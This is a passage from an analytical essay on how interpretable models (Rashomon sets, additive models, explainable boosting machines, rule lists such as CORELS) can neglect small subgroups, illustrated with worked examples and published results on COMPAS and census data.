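A defender of readable models can reply with Rudin's Rashomon set, the collection of models with almost the same overall accuracy. If many readable models are about equally accurate overall, one of them may be more accurate on the subgroup. These models can differ most on small groups, because errors there barely affect overall accuracy.

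Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, measured how much models in such a set can vary. They used an optimisation program to find the scores with the largest gaps in each direction between men and women, while limiting both training error and the number of non-zero coefficients, which correspond to lines in a points score. They also studied decision diagrams, which resemble decision trees whose branches can rejoin. On credit-card records from Taiwan, they found these ranges for the share of men predicted to default minus the share of women:

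| Model | Size limit | Tolerance | Range of the gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points score | 15 coefficients | 1% | −16.0 to +5.9 |
| Points score | 9 coefficients | 1% | No score met both limits |
| Points score | 9 coefficients | 10% | −12.4 to −0.9 |
| Points score | 9 coefficients | 20% | −17.6 to +5.3 |
| Decision diagram | 7 decision points | 1% | −27.9 to +19.3 |

A tolerance of 1% lets the training error rise 1% of the way from the best model's error to the error of always predicting the more common outcome. With 15 coefficients, a lender could choose between scores that were almost equally accurate but favoured different sexes. With 9 coefficients and a 10% tolerance, even the score most favourable to women predicted default slightly more often for women than for men. The decision diagrams allowed a wider choice, but they are harder to read than a tree that checks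 one input at a time, because each decision point could combine several inputs.

Langlade and colleagues describe discrimination against women in the 9-coefficient case as "certifiably inevitable", and suggest that a company could use such a result as a legal defence. The evidence is too weak for that, because the figure of −0.9 is an average over five training samples of 500 people, with a standard deviation of 10.8 points. A certificate that no better score exists for one sample is also weak evidence about the whole population.

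The result also depends on the measure. On American census data, scores with fewer than 20 non-zero coefficients predicted high incomes more often for men than for women, even at a 20% tolerance. But when Langlade and colleagues looked only at people with high incomes, some of these scores predicted high incomes more often for women. None of these figures measures errors in a small subgroup.

Builders also have to search deliberately for a fairer model. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) found that a random model from a Rashomon set is usually much less fair than the fairest one. However, their set contains every sufficiently accurate list of yes-or-no predictions for the people in the data, including many that no readable model could produce. They also cite work by Laufer and colleagues showing that finding the fairest model is computationally hard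 in general, and that its advantage may not carry over to new data. For hybrid models, which pass some cases to a black box, the search must also compare which people the readable part handles, as Jabbar Zare and colleagues do.

The Rashomon reply works when the current model does worse on a subgroup than models of its class have to. If the borrowers in the earlier example had an error rate of 40%, searching the Rashomon set could reduce it to 25% but no lower, because every model in the set belongs to the same class. A search can also find a fairer decision tree, but under Kleinberg and Mullainathan's assumptions some more complex ranking would still improve on it. For a lender with a reasonably fair tree, that improvement may not be worth losing a model that staff can read.

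The search also needs a named group with enough members. In a sample of 500, a 4% group has 20 people, so one mistake changes its error rate by five percentage points. With so few people, a model could easily appear best by chance.

### Unconstrained networks also prefer simple features

The alternative to a readable model is often a neural network that also relies on a simple pattern. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment from 2020 in which Shah and colleagues joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs. A 0 always came with a car, and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to give the right answer. Networks of various sizes relied entirely on the digits, and replacing the photographs did not change their answers. The paper revisits the task and reports that the strongest components of the trained networks do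 respond to the photographs. The networks had apparently learned the harder feature without using it in their predictions.

This preference is called simplicity bias, and it hurts a minority when the simple feature gives the wrong answer for them. Garg and colleagues calculate that if the background matches the correct label in 95% of images, and a network's answer follows the background 98% of the time, about 72% of the network's mistakes will fall on the 5% of images where the background doesn't match. The 98% figure is an assumption.

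A model can take a shortcut even when its class contains a perfect alternative. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) studies a linear model with one input that always indicates the right answer and another that does so for only a share *α* of cases. The analysis predicts that training will favour the unreliable input when

strength of the unreliable input × (2*α* − 1) > strength of the reliable input.

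With a 4% minority, *α* is 0.96, so the unreliable input needs to be only about 9% stronger, compared with twice as strong for a 25% minority. In simulations, the highest loss on the minority during training changed in line with the condition. The failure comes from training, since a linear model could be right every time by ignoring the unreliable input.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain when more data overcomes the preference. They treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. The description has a fixed part, the number of bits needed to specify the model, and a part that grows with every example the model predicts badly. A more complex model becomes worthwhile when

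number of examples > extra bits to describe the model ÷ average bits saved per example.

Suppose the better model takes 1,000 more bits to describe and saves 5 bits on each member of a group that makes up 4% of the data, but nothing on anyone else. The average saving is 0.2 bits per example, so the better model shortens the total description only when there are more than 5,000 examples. If the group made up 1% of the data, more than 20,000 examples would be needed.

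Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits, where colour was an easy but unreliable clue to whether a digit was above or below 5. Networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and switched to shape as the number of examples grew. Across this and a related task, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. Both tasks were artificial and had easily separated features, so the theory's predictions may be less accurate for medical or financial records.

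A flexible network can learn a small group's pattern if it has enough data, but a points score with no line for that pattern cannot, however much data it has. More data did not always make the networks more reliable, though. In the related task, the images also carried watermarks that predicted the label well, but only in the settings the images came from. With enough examples, the networks switched from using the digits' shapes to using the watermarks.

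## Additive models and features that matter only to a few

A points score gives every applicant who meets a condition the same number of points. A generalized additive model replaces these steps with a whole curve for each input. It can fit data much more closely, and a person can still read the curves one at a time. Its formula is

*g*(expected outcome) = *β*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

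The constant *β*₀ is a starting value, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the inputs, and each *f* is the curve for one input. The function *g* sets the scale on which the curves add up. It usually converts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome to log-odds and leaves a numeric prediction, such as a price, unchanged.

Suppose a loan model starts at −1.4, which corresponds to a 20% risk of default. An applicant's balance adds 0.8, the age of their accounts adds 0.5 and their last inquiry subtracts 0.2. The total is −0.3, or a 43% risk. Everyone with the same balance gets the same 0.8, whatever their other inputs, so a plot of the balance curve shows exactly how the model uses the balance for every applicant. However, a model of this form cannot contain interactions.

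### How an explainable boosting machine learns its curves

The explainable boosting machine builds its curves from very small decision trees. The program is part of InterpretML, an open-source library whose documentation page *Explainable Boosting Machine* describes the original procedure. The settings below are the current defaults for yes-or-no outcomes, from the library's *Hyperparameters* page.

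1. The program divides the values of each input into up to 1,024 bins and starts with the same prediction for everyone.
2. It computes each person's residual, which is the actual outcome minus the current prediction.
3. Using the first input alone, it finds the cut-off that best separates high residuals from low ones. It then raises the curve on one side of the cut-off and lowers it on the other, by only 1.5% of the correction that would fit best.
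4. It updates the residuals and does the same with the second input, and so on. After the last input it returns to the first.
5. It stops when predictions for a held-out 15% of the data no longer improve.
6. It repeats the process on 14 different splits of the data and averages the curves.

The cut-offs for each input combine into one lookup table, which the program uses to make predictions. Each correction is so small that the order of the inputs hardly matters. Two correlated inputs therefore get similar chances to explain the same residuals, and the model does not attribute their whole shared effect to the first one.

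### An effect that reverses for 5% of cases

Excluding interactions does the most harm when an input has opposite effects in two groups. Suppose an input *x* is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the outcome *y* equals *x* in a group that makes up 95% of cases and −*x* in the group that makes up the other 5%. Group membership is independent of *x*, and the model has both as inputs.

The average outcome is zero in both groups, so the best curve for group membership is flat. The best curve for *x* is a line whose slope is the weighted average of the two true slopes, 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9. In the majority, the prediction misses by 0.1, a squared error of 0.01. In the minority, it misses by 1.9, a squared error of 3.61. The overall squared error is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 3.61 = 0.19. Since *y* has a variance of 1, the model explains 81% of it. For the minority, however, the model is worse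 than always predicting zero, which would give a squared error of 1.

The overall result looks better as the minority gets smaller, while the minority's own error grows:

| Minority's share | Slope | Variance explained | Squared error, majority | Squared error, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.60 | 36% | 0.16 | 2.56 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 81% | 0.01 | 3.61 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 96% | 0.0004 | 3.92 |

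Someone reading this model would see a rising line for *x* and a flat line for group membership, and could easily conclude that the group makes no difference. Comparing the minority's average prediction with its average outcome would not reveal the mistake either, since both are zero.

More data would leave the slope at 0.9. Training to minimize the worst group's error would reduce the slope to 0 and give both groups a squared error of 1, more than five times the previous overall error. A line with slope −1 would fit the minority perfectly, so the harm comes from making both groups share a curve, which is the feature conflict described earlier. Adding one term for the interaction between *x* and group membership would remove all the error.

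### Features that training leaves out

An additive model can produce the same errors without any interaction in the data. Suppose the outcome always equals a second input, *z*, and *x* agrees with *z* in 95% of cases. A curve for *z* alone would predict every case correctly. If the builder drops *z* to shorten the model, the best remaining curve is again a line for *x* with slope 0.9, and the squared errors are again 0.01 and 3.61. The cause here is feature sparsity, the use of only a few of the available inputs.

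A training program can leave out features that nobody chose to exclude. It may be greedy, always correcting the curve that reduces the average error most instead of taking the inputs in turn. Suppose a rare disease affects 1% of patients, and the model's predictions for them are too low by 0.3. Correcting this would reduce the average squared error by 0.01 × 0.3² = 0.0009. Suppose the predictions are also too low by 0.04 for all men and too high by 0.04 for all women. Correcting that would reduce the error by 0.04² = 0.0016, so the greedy program corrects for sex first, though the mistake is much smaller for each person. If enough common features still need small corrections, training may stop before the program corrects for the disease.

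Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, tested this with two versions of the explainable boosting machine, neither of which used interactions. One cycled through the features, and the other, EBM-BF (for "best first"), chose them greedily. Both were among the nine kinds of additive model they compared on ten datasets, which ranged in size from 457 heart patients to 284,807 card transactions.

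Feature sparsity was measured by stripping a trained model down to its starting value and then putting back one curve at a time, always choosing the most useful. If the first few curves restore nearly all the accuracy, the model is sparse. The measure runs from about 0 for a model that relies on very few features to about 50 for one that relies on all of them equally. The greedy version scored lower than the cycling version on all ten datasets, with an average of 16.2 against 20.4. It was nearly as accurate, ranking cases correctly 86.2% of the time on average, against 86.6% for the cycling version.

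### Losses by group on COMPAS and Adult

Chang and colleagues then measured cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes most, separately for each group in two datasets. COMPAS contains records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the models predicted who would reoffend. Adult contains American census records from 1994, and the models predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. The last column shows the effect of deleting race from the cycling version.

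| Dataset and group | People | Loss, cycling | Loss, greedy | Change | Change when cycling without race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, everyone | 6,172 | 0.586 | 0.589 | +0.49% | +0.10% |
| Black | 3,175 | 0.591 | 0.595 | +0.72% | +0.06% |
| White | 2,103 | 0.590 | 0.590 | −0.02% | −0.01% |
| Other | 343 | 0.542 | 0.550 | +1.45% | +0.31% |
| Asian | 31 | 0.470 | 0.500 | +6.48% | +6.08% |
| Native American | 11 | 0.571 | 0.558 | −2.26% | +1.39% |
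| Adult, everyone | 32,561 | 0.265 | 0.279 | +5.27% | +0.15% |
| White | 27,816 | 0.277 | 0.291 | +5.17% | +0.02% |
| Black | 3,124 | 0.163 | 0.171 | +5.37% | +0.98% |
| Asian/Pacific | 1,039 | 0.309 | 0.326 | +5.61% | +0.73% |
| Indian/Eskimo | 311 | 0.204 | 0.219 | +7.13% | +5.61% |
| Other | 271 | 0.137 | 0.164 | +19.05% | +1.04% |

Greedy training raised the loss more for most of the smaller groups, as Chang and colleagues had expected. But the groups with the largest percentage increase in each dataset, "Other" on Adult and Asian defendants, still had below-average loss, so neither is a blind spot. The increase for "Other" was a large percentage because the group's loss was the lowest to begin with. In absolute terms, its loss rose by 0.027, about twice the overall rise, and stayed well below the loss for white people.

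The COMPAS figures for the smallest groups are also very uncertain. Each run set aside 15% of the records for testing, which would include about five Asian defendants and two Native Americans. The researchers made five runs, but their tables give no margin of error for any group.

The greedy version did better than the cycling version for Native American defendants. Chang and colleagues suggest this may be because the greedy version hardly used sex, since deleting sex from the cycling version reduced the group's loss by 5.32%. The group had only 11 people, so chance could explain the difference just as well.

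The deletions are better evidence than the comparison of the two training methods, because they change only one feature. Removing race raised the loss by 5.61% for the 311 people in the Indian/Eskimo group, but by only 0.15% overall. Someone who checked only the overall loss would probably have judged race unnecessary. But removing race accounts for little of the 19.05% increase in the "Other" group, so greedy training must have neglected something else that mattered there.

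Deleting the sex feature had a similar effect on a much larger group. On Adult, it increased the loss by 5.78% for 10,771 women and by 1.54% for men. Together, these results support the claim that leaving out a feature can increase the loss for one group much more than the average suggests. There are too few results, and the smallest groups are too small, to show how large the increase usually is.

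### Equally accurate models with different curves

Feature sparsity can also mislead people who read the curves. On COMPAS, the greedy version had an almost flat curve for race, which suggests that race makes no difference to the predictions. An additive model built from splines, which are smooth curves, used the same six inputs and showed a strong effect of race. The greedy version ranked defendants correctly 74.5% of the time and the spline model 74.3%, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs.

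Chang and colleagues warn that a flat curve may hide bias. If race is correlated with other inputs, a sparse model can absorb racial differences into those inputs' curves, and a reader who looks only at the curve for race will miss them. They do not claim to know which model is right about COMPAS. The models also differed on other inputs, such as the length of a defendant's stay, which had no effect in a third kind of additive model that tends to produce flat curves, whereas the spline model's predicted risk rose steeply with it.

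A smoothness constraint can also affect a subgroup. One of the ten datasets recorded how well intensive-care patients moved oxygen from their lungs to their blood. Doctors often skipped this test for healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data filled the gaps with the average value, 332. The explainable boosting machine learned a sharp drop in risk at 332. The spline could not bend that quickly, which distorted its curve between about 300 and 600 and made it underestimate the risk for patients who were actually measured in that range.

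Tree-based curves have the opposite weakness. Chang and colleagues generated artificial outcomes from a smooth curve for blood pressure, but the tree-based models still learned a jump at 225. In such tests, which compared learned curves with known true ones, the greedy version had an average worst-case score of 22.8 out of 100 and the cycling version 38.1. Sparsity alone does not explain the greedy version's low score, because the model that favours flat curves was also sparse and scored 53.8.

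Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, explain why accuracy alone cannot settle such disagreements. Predictions depend only on the sum of the curves, so raising one curve by a constant and lowering another by the same amount changes no prediction. Requiring every curve to average zero prevents this, but correlated inputs cause a harder problem called concurvity. If a curve for one input nearly matches a combination of curves for others, part of an effect can be moved between that input and the others with almost no change in the predictions.

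Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this with artificial data in which the outcome depends directly on three inputs, one of which is approximately the square of a fourth. Models that used the correct three inputs had an average error of 0.528, compared with 0.539 for models that used the fourth input instead of its approximate square. An analyst who didn't know how the data were generated would have little reason to prefer either set of curves. In another test, a penalty that makes the curves less correlated did not solve the problem, because the curves still depended on each other nonlinearly.

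This ambiguity can affect predictions as well as explanations for a small subgroup. If two inputs agree for nearly everyone, a curve for either one gives similar results on average, but the choice between them determines the prediction for the few people whose inputs differ, like the 5% in the earlier example with *x* and *z*.

Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to be more cautious about calling additive models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses. They recommend showing experts several equally accurate models instead of one. The advice is sensible, though it gives experts more curves to read. An additive model keeps its more basic advantage, since its curves still describe exactly how it makes its predictions, but they are less reliable as a description of the world.

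The error bands that usually accompany the curves help only partly. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) note that estimating uncertainty normally requires fitting the model many times, which makes it hard to know which features matter. They train the model as a moving average of trees instead of a sum, and derive the uncertainty from that. The later section on testing discusses how wide such intervals become for small groups.

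### The default training method since 2024

The downloadable explainable boosting machine is no longer purely cyclic. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, greedy steps became the default on 8 February 2024. In *Some hyperparameter questions*, a GitHub discussion, a developer explains that pure cycling fitted some features too closely and others not closely enough. The developer calls the first replacement "semi-greedy" because it alternated between cyclic and greedy steps.

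The current defaults go further, with ten greedy steps for each cyclic one. After an initial smoothing stage, the cyclic steps only update the program's estimates of which feature would help most, without changing the curves. This is closer to the greedy version that Chang and colleagues criticised than to the cyclic version they recommended, although the newer program also smooths its curves. No study appears to have measured how the change affects small groups. Users can restore pure cycling by setting greedy_ratio to zero.

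The program also, by default, merges rare categories. If fewer than ten people in the data belong to a category, such as a racial group, it is combined with other rare ones. A curve for race then cannot distinguish the merged groups, even if their outcomes differ.

### Adding terms for pairs of inputs

The most common way to allow interactions in an additive model is to add terms that depend on two inputs at once. The pneumonia model described earlier had ten such terms. Caruana (2020) describes the procedure in a lecture. The program first fits a curve for each single input and freezes these curves. It then computes the residuals, ranks all possible pairs of inputs by how well each pair could explain the residuals, and fits as many of the top pairs as the user wants.

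In the example where the effect of *x* reverses for 5% of cases, the pair of *x* and group membership would explain every residual and rank first. Real data contain many interactions, though, and the ranking again favours the pairs that most reduce the average error. The pair in the example would reduce squared error by 0.19, so it would rank below any pair that reduced it by 0.20, even one that improved predictions only slightly for everyone.

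The explainable boosting machine has included pair terms by default since January 2021, and its developers increased the default number in June 2025 (*Recent Releases of interpret*, Ecosyste.ms). For yes-or-no outcomes, the default is now three pairs per input, so a model of the Adult dataset, which has 14 inputs, has 42 pair terms and 14 curves. A reader who wants to know how the model uses age must look at the age curve and every pair term that includes age. InterpretML's guidance is to consider readability when choosing the number of pairs. For numerical outcomes, it reports the best accuracy with 25 to 50 pairs per input, which it describes as usually too many to interpret.

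Terms for pairs of inputs are also not enough for a subgroup defined by two conditions. *Regionally Additive Models* (Gkolemis, Tzerefos and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the outcome is 8 times one input when two conditions on other inputs hold, which is a quarter of the time, and zero otherwise. The best additive model gives that input a slope of 2 throughout, although the correct slope is always 8 or 0. Adding a term for every pair produces a slope of 6 in the quarter where it should be 8, and slopes of 2, 2 and −2 in the three quarters where it should be 0. Only a term with all three inputs would be exact, and a single ordinary plot cannot show such a term. The explainable boosting machine allows terms of this kind, but according to its release notes they "lose exact global interpretability". A person can still see exactly what each term contributed to one prediction.

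A better choice of interactions can reduce the number needed. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, fit a large black-box model pretrained on many synthetic tables. They find the interactions that most influence its prediction for each record, then add the most frequent ones to an explainable boosting machine. Across 79 small datasets, the resulting models were usually more accurate than those with interactions chosen by the standard ranking. But choosing by frequency could work against a small group, because an interaction that influences few records is counted only a few times. They compared average accuracy and did not test this.

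### Separate curves for different regions

Gkolemis and colleagues train a neural network, search for conditions under which each input affects the network's output consistently, and fit an additive model with a separate curve for each condition. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, the search found only one useful split, which separated the effect of the hour on working days from its effect on other days. Rentals peaked at commuting times on working days and in the afternoon on other days, and a single curve for the hour had blended the two patterns.

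The table shows the typical error (the root mean squared error) in that dataset and in one on Californian house prices:

| Model | Bicycles per hour | House prices |
|---|---|---|
| One curve per input | 132 | $90,000 |
| Curves split by region | 101 | $82,500 |
| One curve per input, plus pairs | 80 | $85,000 |
| Split curves, plus pairs | 74 | $81,000 |
| Neural network | 70 | $58,000 |

A single split reduced the error on the bicycle data by almost a quarter and added only one plot. On the housing data, the model needed 16 curves instead of 8, and even the best additive version performed much worse than the neural network. The search for splits weights each region by its share of the data and accepts a split only if the remaining interactions shrink by at least 20%. A small group therefore has to differ strongly from the rest before it gets its own curve. If the neural network has not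 learned the group's pattern, the search cannot find it.

### Gated experts and subgroup weights

*Neural Additive Experts* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2026) gives each input several curves, called experts. A gate uses all the inputs to set each expert's weight for a particular person. The prediction is still a sum with one contribution per input, but the same balance can contribute a different amount for a shopkeeper than for another borrower.

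A penalty on differences between the experts controls how far the model may depart from an ordinary additive one. Xiong and colleagues score additivity as the share of the variation in an input's contributions that the input's own value explains, averaged over all inputs. With no penalty, the score on house prices was 0.52 and the error was 0.451. The largest penalty raised the score to 1.00, which is fully additive, and the error to 0.582. On an income dataset, by contrast, the method was no more accurate than an explainable boosting machine without pairs.

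They count only one plot per input, whereas the number of plots for models with pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs. But each plot shows a band whose edges are the highest and lowest contributions any expert would give. In the example with *x*, the band could reveal that some people with *x* = 1 get a negative contribution. To find out which people, a reader would have to examine the gate, which combines all the inputs. The band is still useful as a warning, because an ordinary additive model would show a single line with slope 0.9 and no sign of a problem.

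*ADHAM* (Ketenci, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025) uses fewer curves and varies their weights. The model predicts when a patient will die or have another event. All patients share one set of curves, which show how each measurement affects risk over time. A neural network estimates the probability that a patient belongs to each of several hidden subgroups, and each subgroup has its own weights for the curves. In one dataset, age and cancer had large weights in one subgroup, and temperature dominated another. After training, the program merges subgroups that are nearly the same, so there are fewer to read.

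The curves and the table of weights are readable, but the network that assigns patients to subgroups is not. Because the weights cannot be negative, a subgroup can give a curve less weight but cannot flip it. The model could represent a reversed effect only by moving patients between subgroups as their measurements change, and that would happen inside the unreadable network.

If the builder already knows the groups, a simpler method is to estimate a separate effect for each one and pull it towards the common average. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes this as a usual way to handle observed groups, with one common version pulling harder on groups with less information. This protects small groups from extreme estimates, but it can erase a real difference. Suppose a group's own data and the common average get equal weight when the group has 100 members.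 If the average slope is 0.9, a group of 1,000 whose true slope is −1 would get a slope of about −0.83. A group of 20 with the same true slope would get about +0.58, which has the wrong sign.

A more flexible model does not guarantee better predictions for a subgroup either. In simulations with artificial data on gender and ethnicity, *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) reports that random forests often had lower overall error than a linear model but no smaller bias in the subgroups. The heart-attack model described earlier had interaction terms for sex but still found far fewer of the affected women than of the affected men.

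## Rules and trees, and the cases they leave to a default

A rule can combine conditions on several inputs, as in "male and aged 18 to 20", which a single curve in an additive model cannot do. A rule list puts several rules in order, and the first one a person matches determines the prediction. Everyone who matches none of them gets the same default prediction.

The following list, which Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) print in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years:

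1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

A 19-year-old man with no prior offences matches the first rule, so the list predicts that he will reoffend. A 19-year-old woman with three prior offences matches no rule, so the list predicts by default that she will not. A judge can see this contrast and ask whether it makes sense. But the list doesn't show how well the default suits the different people it covers, including most women under 21 and most people over 23.

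The training program gives each rule the more common outcome among the training cases it covers, and chooses the default the same way. If most people left for the default do not reoffend, the list predicts that none of them will, and is wrong about everyone who does. A small group of these people in which nearly everyone reoffends can therefore have an error rate close to 100%, even if the default is usually right.

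Decision trees work in much the same way. A tree is a series of tests, and each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds a prediction. The results along one path form the conditions of a rule. A tree with eight leaves can be rewritten as a list with a rule for each of seven leaves and the eighth as the default. A list is also a lopsided tree, in which each rule that doesn't apply leads to the next. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) notes that a list can be more compact than a tree. A tree has no explicit default, but people who differ in something it never tests can still share a leaf.

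### The smallest group that can get its own rule

Angelino and colleagues developed CORELS, a program that searches for the rule list with the lowest value of

share of training cases the list gets wrong + *λ* × number of rules.

The default does not count as a rule. If *λ* is 0.01, adding a rule carries the same penalty as getting another 1% of the cases wrong.

This penalty sets a minimum size for the group a rule covers. Deleting a rule that covers a share *s* of the data lowers the penalty by *λ* and raises the error by at most *s*, which happens when the rule is right about everyone it covers and the list would be wrong about all of them without it. If *s* is smaller than *λ*, the list scores better without the rule. With *λ* at 0.01 and 10,000 people in the data, no group of fewer than 100 can get its own rule.

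Angelino and colleagues prove the same bound for CORELS. They count only the people not covered by earlier rules, so a condition that 150 people meet can fall short if 60 of them match an earlier rule. They also prove a stricter bound, under which a rule must correctly classify at least a share *λ* of the data. In the same example, a rule that covers 150 people but is right about only 90 of them cannot be in the best list.

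The real minimum is often higher, because the default gets some of the group right. Suppose a rule is right about a share *q* of the people it covers, and the default predicts the opposite outcome. Without the rule, the list would still be right about the remaining 1 − *q*. The rule therefore reduces the overall error by *s* × (2*q* − 1), and it pays for itself only if *s* is at least *λ* ÷ (2*q* − 1). With *λ* at 0.01, this gives:

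| Share of the group the rule gets right | Smallest group, as a share of the data | Smallest group among 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00% | 100 |
| 90% | 1.25% | 125 |
| 80% | 1.67% | 167 |
| 60% | 5.00% | 500 |

In the last row, the default misclassifies 60% of the group, and a separate rule would reduce that to 40%. The best list would still leave out the rule if the group had 499 members, almost 5% of the data.

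Some groups need to be larger still because one rule cannot describe them. In the earlier example of an effect that reverses for 5% of cases, the outcome equals an input *x* for the majority and −*x* for the minority. A list can fit both groups with two rules:

1. If *x* is 1 and the person is in the majority, predict 1.
2. Otherwise, if *x* is −1 and the person is in the minority, predict 1.
3. Otherwise, predict −1.

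The second rule covers half the minority, or 2.5% of the data. This exceeds the 1% penalty for adding a rule, so the best list keeps it. If the minority made up only 1.5% of the data, the rule would cover 0.75%, and the best list would drop it and be wrong about half the minority. The hypothesis class would still contain a perfect model, but the penalty would stop training from selecting it.

CORELS can prove that no other list built from the same candidate rules has a lower total of error and penalty on the training data. This proof is useful because most older programs build trees and lists one step at a time, without measuring how far the result is from the best one. But it doesn't guarantee good predictions for any particular group. If ten unrelated groups each make up 0.9% of the data, a list proven optimal could still be wrong about every member of all ten, which would add nine percentage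 points to the overall error.

More data does not lower the minimum share of people a rule must cover. The penalty for adding a rule grows with the dataset, whereas the penalty for a more complex model is fixed in the compression theory described earlier. A rule must cover 100 people out of 10,000, or 10,000 out of a million.

A builder can reduce *λ*, but the list may then become too long to read. Angelino and colleagues prove that the best list has at most 1 ÷ (2*λ*) rules, which is 50 when *λ* is 0.01 and 500 when it is 0.001. They treat ten rules as a rough upper limit for a readable list. A builder who already knows of a small group can instead count mistakes in it more heavily, which makes a rule for that group easier to justify.

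Longer lists cannot remove every error. If two people have the same recorded features but different outcomes, any list must be wrong about one of them. CORELS uses only yes-or-no features, so a builder has to divide inputs such as age into ranges, which makes more people look identical. An auditor can count these unavoidable mistakes within a subgroup to see how much of the subgroup's error a longer list might remove.

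The minimum group size also depends on the type of rule list. Angelino and colleagues note that their bounds do not hold for falling rule lists, in which the predicted risk must decrease from each rule to the next. This order helps readers find the people at highest risk.

### Candidate rules and minimum support

Before CORELS starts its search, another program mines the data for candidate conditions and usually discards those with too little support, which is the share of the data that meets a condition. *Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists* describes the same first step for a different method.

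A minimum support equal to *λ* doesn't change the best list, because the penalty already excludes any rule with less support. But the two are set separately, and both default to 0.01 in the imodels source code on DagsHub. Someone who lowers the penalty to 0.001 to help small groups but leaves the minimum support at 0.01 will still get no rules for groups below 1% of the data.

Mining can impose other limits. In a study of models that combine rules with a black box, Jabbar Zare and colleagues required a support of at least 1%, allowed at most two conditions per rule and kept no more than the 300 rules with the most support. Two of their three datasets reached the 300-rule limit, so the effective minimum support may have been higher than 1%. One of these contained 208,358 employment records, where even 1% is more than 2,000 people. With only two conditions, no single rule could describe a group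 such as women over 65 without a degree, however large the group was.

### Why rules for small groups are often wrong

Rules and leaves that cover few training cases, known as small disjuncts, tend to be wrong much more often than larger ones, which is a good reason to avoid very small rules. Weiss and Provost (2011), in *Learning When Training Data are Costly*, attribute this finding to earlier work, including a 1989 study by Holte and colleagues.

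Chance can produce many such rules. Suppose half of all cases have some outcome, and 1,000 candidate conditions unrelated to it each cover three training cases. About 125 of these conditions will cover only cases with the outcome. A program that looks for accurate rules will find them, but they will be right only half the time on new cases.

Requiring each rule to cover a minimum share of the data is a crude protection against chance patterns. In a dataset of 500 people, a 1% minimum allows rules based on five cases, which can easily fit by luck. In a dataset of a million, the same minimum excludes a group of 9,000, which is more than enough to establish a strong pattern.

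Weiss and Provost's own experiment, first published in 2003, shows how badly trees can predict rare outcomes. They used C4.5, a standard program for building decision trees, on 26 datasets with two possible outcomes. The rarer outcome made up between 3.9% and 49.9% of cases. In all 26 datasets, the trees were wrong more often about test cases with the rarer outcome. The averages were:

| | Rarer outcome | More common outcome |
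|---|---|---|
| Error on test cases that had this outcome | 41.4% | 10.1% |
| Error when the tree predicted this outcome | 33.9% | 13.8% |
| Training cases per leaf that predicted this outcome | 8.8 | 27.4 |

For example, in one dataset the task was to recognise the letter A, which made up 3.9% of the examples. The trees missed 41.5% of the As and mistook 1.2% of the other letters for As. Overall, they were wrong less than 3% of the time.

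Weiss and Provost give several reasons for these differences. Leaves that predict the rarer outcome usually cover fewer training cases, so they are more prone to the problem of small disjuncts. A small sample may also contain no examples of some types of rare case. Because training aims for overall accuracy, a tree tends to predict the more common outcome when the evidence is unclear. Even a tree with random leaves would be wrong more often when it predicted the rarer outcome, because fewer cases have it.

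The experiment's design probably increased the errors. The researchers made each training set no larger than the number of rare cases available, so that they could later compare different mixtures of outcomes. Each training set for the letter task therefore had about 585 examples, only about 23 of them As. They also did not prune the trees, so they kept branches that may fit only the training data.

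A rare outcome is also not a subgroup in the sense used here, because an auditor cannot tell from the inputs alone which cases have it. The experiment is strong evidence that trees neglect rare outcomes, but only indirect evidence about groups such as older women. This neglect will show most clearly in a group's error rate if many of its members have the rare outcome.

### Neural networks built from rules

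Several recent neural networks store rules in their weights, so they can be trained like other networks. In *Symbolic Branch Networks*, Rodríguez-Salas (2025) turns each path in a collection of decision trees, without its final leaf, into a unit of a network. One set of weights connects the path's features to the unit, and another connects the unit to the possible outcomes. In the main version, training adjusts only the first set. Neither set can gain new connections.

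The network was more accurate than XGBoost on 19 of 28 datasets with three or more outcomes and less accurate on six. Results were more mixed on datasets with two outcomes, which are common in lending and criminal justice.

The method multiplies each path's evidence by the share of training cases that reach it, so paths that few cases reach start with weaker connections to outcomes. Training can partly compensate by rescaling the units, but it's unclear whether it does so for small groups. Rodríguez-Salas reports accuracy and similar measures for whole datasets but not for subgroups.

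These networks are also harder to read than a rule list. They contained between 341 and 47,645 units, depending on the dataset. Each unit keeps the features from its original path in the tree but not the cut-offs. For example, a reader can tell that a unit uses age and income, but not that the path was for people under 25 with low incomes. The unit may also respond to people who would never have followed that path.

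Carrow, Erwin and colleagues, in *Neural Reasoning Networks*, build a network from "and" and "or" operations whose inputs range from 0 (false) to 1 (true). In its usual setting, an "and" operation computes

1 − the sum of weight × (1 − input) over all its inputs,

and replaces any negative result with 0. If an input has a weight of 1, the result is 0 whenever that input is false. If its weight is 0.1 and all the other inputs are true, the result falls only to 0.9. A condition with a small weight therefore hardly matters.

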